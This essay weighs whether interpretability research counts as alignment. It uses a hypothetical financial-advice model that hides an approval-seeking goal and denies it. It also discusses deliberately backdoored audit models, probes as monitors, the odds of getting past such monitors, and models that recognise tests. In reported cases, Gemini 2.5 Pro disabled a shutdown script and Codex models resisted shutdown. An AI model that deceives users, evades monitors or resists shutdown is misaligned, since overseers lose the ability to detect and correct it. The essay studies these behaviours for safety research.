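# Whether interpretability counts as alignment research, and what follows for where safety researchers work

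## Interpretability, alignment and control, and how the question arose

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, usually by studying the numbers inside it. Alignment work aims to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users want. Both usually count as parts of AI safety, which covers all work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is part of alignment or a separate line of work. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the answer affects counts of how many people work on alignment, and those counts inform advice to newcomers about which kinds of work need more people.

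### A model with a hidden goal

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A company trains a language model to give financial advice. During training, human raters check each answer against the facts and give high scores only to accurate ones. The company hopes that the model will learn to aim at accuracy, but it learns to aim at the reader's approval instead. Nobody could have told the difference during training, because the raters approved only of accurate answers. After release, most users can't check the answers, and the model starts telling them what they want to hear and denies doing so when asked.

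Three teams at the company work on the problem. The internals team finds the goal by studying the model's inner workings. The training team changes the training so that the goal doesn't arise, for instance by adding questions that look impossible to check but whose answers the company knows. The containment team leaves the goal in place and limits the harm the model could do. A person has to approve any transfer of money, and staff review a share of the advice before it goes out.

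Researchers now build models of roughly this kind on purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations that displayed it, others from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown it. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals something, so the researchers trained them further, in two different ways, not to confess. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models. Unlike with the financial adviser, the researchers know what each hidden behaviour is because they put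 it there, so they can mark an investigator's guess as right or wrong.

### Alignment and control

The best-known narrow definition of alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

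By this standard, the financial adviser is misaligned because of its goals. A model that gave equally bad advice out of ignorance, while doing its best to help, would count as aligned.

Christiano admitted that the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for a machine-learning system to have a motive, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. He did rule out equating a system's motive with whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximise it.

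Inner alignment is the part of alignment concerned with whether a model has the goal its training was meant to give it, since a trained system may pursue something other than what training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines two related terms in its glossary. In goal misspecification, developers train the system towards an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what they intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. The adviser is a case of misgeneralisation, because the raters' scores were right every time. If the raters had lacked the facts and rewarded pleasing errors, the scores would have been at fault, and it would have been a case of misspecification.

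Other definitions differ in emphasis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That emphasis matters a great deal when a model has a hidden goal. The adviser behaved faultlessly throughout training, so it would have passed a test of behaviour under training conditions even though it fails Christiano's definition. The Consensus's glossary also warns that authors use these terms in ways that aren't equivalent, and offers its definitions only as a guide to its own usage.

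The word "control" also has several meanings. Among safety researchers it now commonly means work meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is not aligned, which is what the containment team does. The Singapore glossary defines it more broadly, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired, whether or not anyone suspects its motives. There is also an older, wider sense. Christiano first described his problem as part of "the control problem", a phrase he took from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That phrase covered every way of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. Alignment was then one approach to control, which was to avoid the difference in preferences altogether. Christiano expressly excluded measures such as locking the AI in a secure box from his problem.

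### What the internals team does

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. When given a prompt, the network combines it with the parameters in simple arithmetic steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies networks using these numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for having understood a network's mechanisms: being able to use that knowledge to predict the network's behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

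Interpretability researchers can start from a concept and look for where the network represents it, or they can take the network apart and try to work out what each piece is for.

A probe belongs to the first approach. The internals team collects answers in which the adviser told the truth and answers in which it told a user something pleasant and false, records the activations behind each, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier can then score the activations behind any new answer. The team has to know in advance what it is looking for, and it needs good examples. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that a probe detects correlations. If most of the false answers in the sample were about pensions, the classifier may have learned to detect that topic instead of falsehood.

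Steering changes a model's activations while it is running. Sheshadri and colleagues computed one of their steering directions by taking the difference between the activations that paired honest and dishonest responses produced at one layer of the network. They then added that difference to the activations at every position in the text as the model wrote. The internals team could do the same to the adviser and see whether its answers to uncheckable questions change. In the best-known public demonstration, researchers strengthened a direction that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Anthropic's model Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

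Sparse autoencoders are for the case in which nobody yet knows what to look for. The obvious plan would be to inspect the network's neurons one at a time, but a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each a direction of its own and using only a few at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum,

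x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which the d's are fixed directions from a large learned dictionary and each f is a number for how active that direction is at the moment. Training pushes the sum to be close to x while keeping nearly all of the f's at zero. A researcher then looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and guesses at a label. With luck, one label for the adviser might be "the reader can't check this".

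The approximation loses a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### Which team is doing alignment?

By Christiano's definition, the training team is clearly doing alignment research, since it changes what the model is trying to do, and the containment team clearly isn't. The internals team is harder to classify. Its discovery doesn't change the adviser's goal, but the company can hardly correct a fault it doesn't know about, and the training team will want to find out whether its new training removed the goal or taught the model to hide it better. The answer depends on whether "alignment" covers only work that changes a model's goals or also work that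 makes such a change possible. Christiano's definition doesn't settle this, because it describes a property of AI systems rather than a way to classify research projects.

Later sources differ on whether interpretability counts as alignment. Read literally, the Singapore wording excludes the internals team, because finding a goal neither creates nor modifies a model. But the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists interpretability among the objectives of alignment, partly because a dishonest model can mislead anyone who judges it by behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call the search for hidden behaviours "alignment auditing", a term that covers the internals team's job.

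The same tool, built by the same people, can also fall under any of the three headings, depending on how the company uses it. If the internals team uses steering to subtract the approval-seeking direction in the released product, it is modifying the model. If it leaves its probe running after release to flag doubtful answers, it is monitoring a deployed system, which would count as control under the Singapore glossary.

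### From circuits to hundreds of researchers

Researchers were trying to interpret machine-learning models long before language models became a safety concern. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish early work on models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, from later attempts to explain why a large network made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of the more general question of how a network solves a whole class of problems.

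In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah with one of the first truly systematic programmes of interpretability research, which Olah pursued at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Until 2020 the work dealt with image models. Researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and could trace how they were connected. The car neuron became active when wheel neurons fired below the body of the car. Connected groups of parts like this are called circuits, and from 2020 Olah and colleagues studied them in their own right.

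The group turned to language models at Anthropic in 2021. It soon found simple mechanisms for copying and for matching patterns in a sequence, but then got stuck because most neurons in these models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which several groups took up in parallel, allowed the work to progress again. Anthropic used them to identify more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers then returned to circuits, now in language models. When they asked a model about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could follow its activity from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

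The case for treating all this as safety research rested on the concern that models might deceive people. Amodei compared testing a model for deceit through its outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The adviser that denies seeking approval is the same problem on a smaller scale. In the long run, Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, regardless of the model's answers about itself.

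In his introduction to the July 2025 interview, Wiblin says the field had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds, and Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred. Both figures are rough and cover only mechanistic interpretability.

By then, doubts about the growth were coming from inside the field. Nanda, one of its founding figures, told Wiblin that he no longer saw a path to understanding models deeply and reliably. He had once given interpretability a low chance of enormous success, and now gave it a high chance of moderate success. The published summary of the interview lists reasons why mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research" and reasons why it still needs people. Amodei, by contrast, called it an ideal time to join the field, said it needed many more independent and academic researchers, and urged rival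 companies to put more resources into it.

### The word and the work

Nanda and Amodei disagreed about where people should work, not about what "alignment" means. The summary of Nanda's interview describes interpretability as too popular, but its phrase "other alignment research" implies that interpretability is alignment research. Someone could also consistently hold that interpretability isn't alignment research but is still the best area for a new researcher to work in.

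The two questions get confused when people count researchers by field. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people in the world do what the internals team does, 30 do what the training team does and 20 do what the containment team does. If interpretability counts as alignment, 130 people work on alignment, and control looks badly neglected by comparison. If it doesn't, 30 people work on alignment, and alignment and control look about equally short of people. The definition changes the count, but not the work anyone does or how much good one more person on the training team would do. Deciding where the next researcher should go requires judging what that person would add on each team and what the other teams would lose.

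## Arguments for and against counting interpretability as alignment

People who disagree about whether interpretability counts as alignment are often using different tests without saying so. Some ask whether the work improves a model, and others ask whether it helps solve a problem that everyone already counts as alignment. Other possible tests are what kind of safety argument the work supports and what the researchers are trying to achieve. These tests often give different answers for interpretability, although they mostly give the same answer for research on training methods.

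### Changing the model

In 2023 Anthropic described its safety strategy in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company was failing to address inner alignment, which the reader considered the biggest challenge. The recent plans of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture all seemed to the reader to target only interpretability and outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective for training to reward.

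In one exchange, a participant told a reader that it was unclear how far interpretability would be enough to deal with failures of inner alignment, but added, "I definitely think interpretability research should count as inner alignment research". The reader called the question mostly semantic but disagreed: "Observing properties doesn't automatically get you good properties." The reader considered mechanistic interpretability "inner" but not alignment, and thought it clearer to keep the terms separate than to call everything alignment.

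The best argument for this test is that the reader wanted to know whether anyone was working on giving models the right goals. If a company employs fifty people to inspect its models and nobody who can change what they find, counting all fifty as inner alignment researchers obscures the fact that nobody is doing that work. In the financial adviser example, the internals team could identify the adviser's goal every year for ten years without changing it.

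Applied consistently, though, the test excludes far more than interpretability. When the reader asked whether mechanistic interpretability was the only inner alignment work Anthropic did, Ethan Perez, a researcher there, listed other projects around his team. One was to build deceptive models in order to study them. Another measured whether models already had abilities that deception would require, such as awareness of their own situation. A third examined whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it solves a task. All three observe models, so the objection to interpretability applies equally to them. Only one project on the list, on using models that predict instead of training agents that act, was a proposal for building a safer kind of system.

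Requiring alignment research to give a model good properties also excludes research that fails, as most research does. If a new training method leaves a model as flattering as before, it has given no model any good property, but nobody would conclude that the team had stopped doing alignment research. To include the team's work, the test has to count attempts to give a model good properties, and then it is no longer a test of effects.

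### Solving the problem

The other side of the 2023 exchange can make a good case that if good behaviour can't show whether a model has the wrong goal, then finding out is part of solving the alignment problem, much as diagnosis is part of medicine.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) make this argument at length in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*. Their main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during training but pursues a hidden objective once in use. Training on human feedback improves a model's answers without checking the reasoning behind them, whereas interpretability offers a way to look for the hidden objective directly. They call interpretability "a necessary but incomplete solution to the alignment problem".

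Anthropic classified its own work in a similar way. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* distinguishes "alignment capabilities" research, which develops new methods for making models safer, from "alignment science", which involves understanding those methods and exposing their limitations. Anthropic compared the first to a blue team and the second to a red team, and it put interpretability in the second group. On this view, looking for failures is as much a part of alignment research as trying to prevent them.

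One reply is that being necessary for alignment isn't enough to make work alignment research. Aligning a model also takes chips and electricity, and nobody counts power engineers as alignment researchers. A defender can say that electricity serves every kind of AI work, whereas the search for hidden goals serves alignment in particular. That's fair, but it justifies counting only part of interpretability. Working out how a network adds two numbers teaches us something about networks in general, but it may not help anyone find a hidden goal.

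The claim that looking inside is necessary could also turn out to be false. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated a worrying result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. As the team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it began by reading the model's written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which of two instructions came first. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without having studied its activations at all. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

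Gemini wasn't hiding anything, so the case is weak evidence about models that do hide things. But it does show that people can answer some questions about a model's motives without examining its internals. If detection counts as alignment research because solving alignment requires it, then detection by any method counts, and work on a model's internals counts only to the extent that it detects something.

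### "Wouldn't" and "couldn't without getting caught"

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (2024), Mark Xu sorted the work differently while urging many of his readers to move from alignment to control. He defined alignment as ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do", and used "control" in its usual sense among safety researchers.

In the replies to Xu's post, one commenter objected that research topics don't divide neatly into alignment and control. The commenter considered the theory of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, clearly alignment, and denying a model internet access clearly control. But they listed interpretability among many topics that could be either, along with anomaly detection, capability evaluations and the search for inputs that make models behave badly. Xu had already partly conceded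 this by naming interpretability techniques in his post among the research useful for both.

A co-author of the post on control by Redwood Research, the organisation whose work Xu was recommending, also replied. The co-author agreed that classifying research directions wasn't very productive, and said the distinction was meant to separate two reasons for thinking that things will be fine: "the AI wouldn't do bad stuff" and "the AI couldn't do bad stuff without getting caught".

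The distinction is useful because the two reasons require different evidence. Suppose the company leaves a probe running on the released adviser and wants to claim that any fraud would come to light. It has to assume that the adviser is trying to get past the probe, and it has to find out by independent means how often the probe would catch it. The Redwood co-author added that safety then depends on how many actions an AI needs in order to cause huge problems. A little arithmetic shows why. If the probe catches each dishonest answer with probability q, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that n dishonest answers all get through is

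(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the probe catches each lie with probability q = 0.3, a fraud that takes one lie succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a fraud that takes ten succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. The second figure assumes that the probe catches each lie independently, which is generous to the probe because a model can repeat a kind of lie that the probe misses. Neither figure measures whether the adviser has a goal of deceiving anyone. A company claiming that it has no such goal would need evidence about the adviser's goals. A probe might contribute some, for instance by showing whether an answer that looked honest in a test came with a pattern of activations associated with dishonesty.

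This is a poor way to classify researchers. The first commenter accepted the distinction between alignment and control for a company's plan, but not for research, "most of which helps with both". Someone improving probes usually can't know whether a company will use them to check a training run or to monitor a product. Some interpretability work doesn't fit either reason. The Redwood co-author mentioned work toward a rough understanding of how AIs make decisions, which doesn't very directly make a model less likely to scheme but "could help with a bunch of stuff".

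### What the researchers are after

Perez answered the LessWrong reader by appealing to the projects' purpose. He said his team had chosen them largely because it was very concerned about inner alignment, and he added in the same comment that it was pretty unclear how useful any of them would be. The main advantage of classifying research by its purpose is that nobody has to wait for results, and failed projects count as much as successful ones.

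However, people can have more than one purpose at a time. Nanda's team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it still hoped this would ultimately help advanced AI go well, but that in practice it mainly focused on getting closer to a general, deep understanding. The work was safety research if judged by that ultimate hope, but basic science if judged by what guided the team's decisions from week to week. The team also suspects that curiosity-driven basic science attracts more researchers than its value justifies, because many find it appealing. If so, a stated interest in safety is weak evidence about why someone chose a particular project.

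Researchers also use interpretability results for purposes the original authors didn't intend. A commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* pointed to Hyena, a network design from a Stanford lab meant to rival the transformer, the standard design for language models. Its creators cited Anthropic's interpretability papers as motivation for their design choices. Many people also study the insides of networks without any particular interest in safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some writers use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean roughly the community around Olah's and Anthropic's papers on circuits. The paper favors a broader usage that includes earlier and parallel work on language processing and computer vision.

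Suppose a computer-vision group and a safety group publish the same probe. If research is classified by its purpose, only the safety group has done alignment research. That would be a strange way to measure how much useful alignment research exists. It is a more reasonable way to track where people who care about alignment work, because the vision researchers were never going to join the training team.

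### Four pieces of work

The table compares the results of the tests on four cases. In the second column, detection work counts as part of inner alignment.

| Work | Does it change the model for the better? | Does it help to solve inner alignment? | Which safety argument does it support? | Is its purpose alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering a circuit in a small model | No | Disputed | None yet | Depends on the researcher |
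| A probe used as a monitor | No | Yes, if it looks for dishonesty | Mostly "couldn't without getting caught" | Usually control |
| Steering used to repair an alignment test | No | Yes | "Wouldn't" | Yes |
| Internals used to shape training | Yes, if it works | Yes | "Wouldn't" | Usually |

Suppose a researcher explains the circuit that a small language model uses to continue a phrase it has already seen. The explanation doesn't change the model, and nobody needs an argument that such a small model is safe. Whether the explanation helps with inner alignment depends on whether the same methods will work on large models and on goals. Today, only the researcher's motives could make this work count as alignment.

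Whether the probe counts as alignment work depends on what it is used to detect. If it detects dishonest answers from the adviser, it gives some evidence about whether the adviser has the wrong goal. Companies can also use probes to catch users who ask for help with something dangerous, but that use addresses the user's intentions rather than the model's goals.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so good behaviour in alignment tests was no longer strong evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and the model then behaved worse. An alignment test is meant to show what a model would do when it doesn't think it is being tested, so anyone who counts testing as alignment work should also count this repair to the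 test. Judged only by its effect, the repair looks like the opposite of alignment work, because the researchers changed only the copy under test and made it behave worse.

In the training case, suppose the training team finds the direction in the adviser's activations that represents the reader's approval and blocks it during training, so the adviser has to learn to give good answers some other way. If this works, the adviser never acquires the bad goal. The tests give the same result here, and would continue to do so until someone used the same technique for something unrelated, such as making a chatbot less wordy.

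### Does the name matter?

Nanda and his colleagues would say that people with interpretability skills should work on the most important problems they can, whatever the work is called. Their post announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest method that might work and measuring success on a concrete task. Nanda describes its scope as broad and says it includes much that isn't mechanistic interpretability. Under the heading "Is This Really Mech Interp?" the team answers that it is not, and adds that this is the wrong question.

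An appendix to the post defines the terms all the same. "Mechanistic" means using a model's internals, and "interpretability" means trying to understand or explain its behaviour. Crossing the two gives four kinds of work:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **With the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals" |
| **Without them** | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

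The team once limited itself to the top left quadrant and now includes all but the bottom right. Reading Gemini's written reasoning belongs to the bottom left. The top right has no established name, and the team admits its own label is sloppy.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* puts the steering on Sonnet 4.5 in the top right, as work with internals that isn't interpretability. The post says the internals were used for "control", which here has yet another sense, making a model behave differently. By the same reasoning, the probe that watches the adviser and the intervention in the adviser's training belong there too, because neither has to explain anything. Of the four pieces of work, that leaves only the circuit in the small model as mechanistic interpretability, and it has the weakest claim to be alignment. Two people may therefore agree on every detail, yet one says interpretability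 is obviously alignment, thinking of the training intervention, and the other says it obviously isn't, thinking of the circuit.

Nanda's team is asking what a person with certain skills should do next, and the name doesn't matter for that question. It does matter for a headcount, because whoever makes one has to assign each person to a category. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to be careful with names. Some newer tools turn a model's activations into an explanation in ordinary language, but nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the explanation. Such a tool might report that the model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activations contain no such reasoning. The tool may still be useful, but a company that classifies it as interpretability could come to believe that it understands a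 model when it only has a plausible explanation.

Sengupta and colleagues care much more than Nanda does about how interpretability relates to alignment. They want developers to treat interpretability as a design principle for alignment that shapes a model's architecture and training objectives from the start, instead of a diagnostic tool to apply after training. Developers would favour designs that are easier to inspect, such as ones with separate modules, and would use what they learned about circuits to direct training on human feedback. The objection that observing a model's properties doesn't produce good ones would then be much weaker, because developers would use their observations to build the model.

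This is a proposal about what interpretability should become, so it can't settle whether the people who do it now count as alignment researchers. The authors work at the lab of AryaXAI, an AI vendor, and say they plan to release an interpretability toolkit, so they have some stake in the conclusion. They report no experiments of their own. They do acknowledge that circuit tracing isn't yet tractable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model that nobody has tested.

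### Disagreements about words and about facts

One way to test whether a disagreement is verbal is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they knew exactly what a piece of work does. The two sides of the 2023 exchange would still disagree. Both accepted that interpretability might not be enough, and neither claimed that looking at a model improves it. They differed over whether to call that work alignment, so the reader was right that this part was mostly semantics.

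One objection to Xu was also about definitions. The commenter who rejected his division of topics pointed out that his definitions seem to make control part of alignment, since an AI that behaves well only because it would otherwise get caught is still doing what people want. The remedy was to define alignment by what a model is trying to do, as Christiano's definition already does, or by what it reliably does in any setting. Choosing between these definitions doesn't establish how much a monitor improves safety.

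Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. The most important is whether people can ever establish from behaviour alone that a capable model has no hidden goal. If they can, interpretability is one of several detection methods, and its value depends on whether it is more reliable or takes fewer resources than the others. Otherwise, nobody will solve inner alignment without it, and listing it as a separate field would only be a choice about classification. Neither side has shown that it's right, and the Gemini case can't settle the question because that model's written reasoning revealed its confusion.

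Researchers also disagree about a factual question, whether findings from small models apply to larger ones. Sengupta and colleagues describe studies of toy models as blueprints for regulating similar reasoning in larger systems. Nanda's team thinks researchers working with tiny models too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise, and it asks such projects for a more convincing link to safety. The team's view deserves more weight because its members spent years on the ambitious programme and were disappointed by their own progress as well as other people's. Even so, they don't rule out that the programme would succeed with more time and investment.

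The LessWrong reader had also originally asked a factual question, whether Anthropic had people working on how to give a model the right goals. Calling interpretability "inner alignment" couldn't answer that question, and Perez answered it by naming the projects.

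## How understanding a model could help to align it, and what has been shown

A theory of impact is a step-by-step account of how research would reduce the risk from AI. Nanda published a list of 20 such theories for interpretability. The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through the list and rejected most of it. His broadest objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

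Prompting a model, reading its written reasoning and searching its training data are all fairly easy, so work on a model's internals needs to achieve something that these methods don't. Four uses would bear directly on alignment. Researchers could use a model's internals to find a hidden goal, to repair tests that the model has learned to recognise, or to correct its training. They could also learn enough about how models work to invent new alignment methods.

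### Finding a hidden goal

An auditor starts with a finished model and no particular suspicion, and looks for concepts that are active inside the model when the task gives no reason for them. The auditor then guesses at a goal that would explain them, and tests the guess by predicting how the model will behave in a new situation. If the financial adviser had an active feature for "the reader can't check this", the auditor might guess that the adviser flatters people who can't check its answers, and test this with questions whose answers only seem uncheckable. If the guess holds up, someone still has to retrain or withdraw the model.

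In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of whether teams could uncover a model's hidden objective. They taught a model about systematic errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. Four teams who knew none of this had to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Between them, those three used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

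This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears, because the three successful teams also had the training data, which included a small number of obviously suspicious documents about the errors. Nanda's team admired the experiment but pointed out that some solutions amounted to a fancy search of the data by meaning, and doubted that this would work on a real case. One of the researchers behind the game later agreed that such a search was a good baseline and that it made the sparse autoencoder's success less impressive. The fourth team's failure doesn't show whether access to the internals made the difference, because that team lacked both the internals and the data. The financial adviser picked up its goal from ordinary ratings, so its training data would contain no document describing the goal.

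A more recent technique doesn't depend on telltale documents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. Take the activations h at some layer of the network. If someone nudged them slightly, how would the network's final activations change, at this point in the text and at every later point? The answer for one prompt is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these tables over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

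J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into word scores, ranks the words that h generally makes the model more likely to produce. The averaging separates this general tendency from what the model happens to produce in one context.

The researchers tried the lens on two models they knew had bad dispositions. In one that had learned to appease the biases of reward models, the list included "reward" and "bias". In another that tended to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who saw "secretly" next to an ordinary-looking piece of code would know to inspect that code. However, such words are easier to interpret for someone who already knows what is wrong with the model. In its basic form, the lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word), and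 its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network's layers.

Segerie's main objection to auditing is that there may be nothing to find when the auditor looks. He took the point from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who compared a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model can be disposed to seize an opportunity without having thought about it. Likewise, the adviser might represent nothing like a lie until someone asks it a question whose answer they can't check, so the auditor has to think to ask one.

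Segerie also argued that features aren't good or bad in themselves. A feature that resembles a gun may only mean that the model can recognise guns. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. It matters much less to an auditor who treats a feature as a lead and then checks the model's behaviour. Hubinger didn't share Segerie's conclusion. He replied that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but not on his view that the alternatives are even harder.

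### How often an audit would miss

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer believes interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Many people do believe this, because behaviour is easy to fake and faking one's own thoughts seems much harder. He thinks they are rightly strict about behavioural tests but don't apply the same standard to interpretability. The best tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and an auditor can't be sure that nothing important is in that part.

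He suggests defining "highly reliable" roughly as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither kind of method to reach that for AI far smarter than people without a breakthrough. He instead recommends a portfolio of methods, some of which need no access to the model's internals. For example, a tester can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested, or ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability would add a signal whose errors are less correlated with the errors of these methods.

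How much that adds depends on the correlation. If a behavioural test misses a misaligned model with probability a, and a test of its internals misses it with probability b, both miss it with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss. Suppose each test misses one misaligned model in ten. If the misses are independent, both tests miss 1 per cent of such models. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5 per cent, which is only a modest improvement on using one test. Three independent tests of this quality would reach Nanda's 99.9 per cent, at least for detection, but independence is difficult to get. A model that recognises when it is being tested can pass every behavioural test at once, so ten behavioural tests may be worth little more than one. A test of internals could help a great deal here even if it is no more accurate than the others.

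Nanda is cautious about his own forecast, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued that finding deception may not be enough if other people have to be convinced. The company's managers might withdraw the adviser after seeing it lie to a customer, but a pattern in its activations might not persuade them to give up the revenue.

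### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Some of the best evidence for Segerie's complaint comes from researchers who expected sparse autoencoders to do well. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether these tools help to detect prompts in which a user intends harm. They hoped that a detector built from a few understandable features would rely on the concept itself rather than accidental patterns, and so keep working on unfamiliar prompts. That hope matters for audits too, even though the test concerned the user's intent and not the model's.

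The team used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to drop its restrictions. In some harmless prompts, the user quoted something alarming but only wanted the words counted. The final test used different jailbreaks from those in training.

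The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using around 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

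Part of the explanation is that the sparse autoencoder discards useful information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team couldn't tell whether the rest was due to a fault in the tool or a sign that "harmful intent" isn't a simple concept inside the model, and noted that other groups had similar results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that ordinary probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour, a task closer to what an alignment audit needs.

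Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. Early in the project, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking at punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. But simpler methods may also find such flaws. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data, although they didn't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

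Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and turned to other work. Nanda, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Segerie had meanwhile grown more hopeful. In a later review of his own post, he said some of its claims were now wrong, mainly because of progress with sparse autoencoders and with methods that work on broad patterns of activity. The DeepMind results suggest he may have conceded too much on sparse autoencoders.

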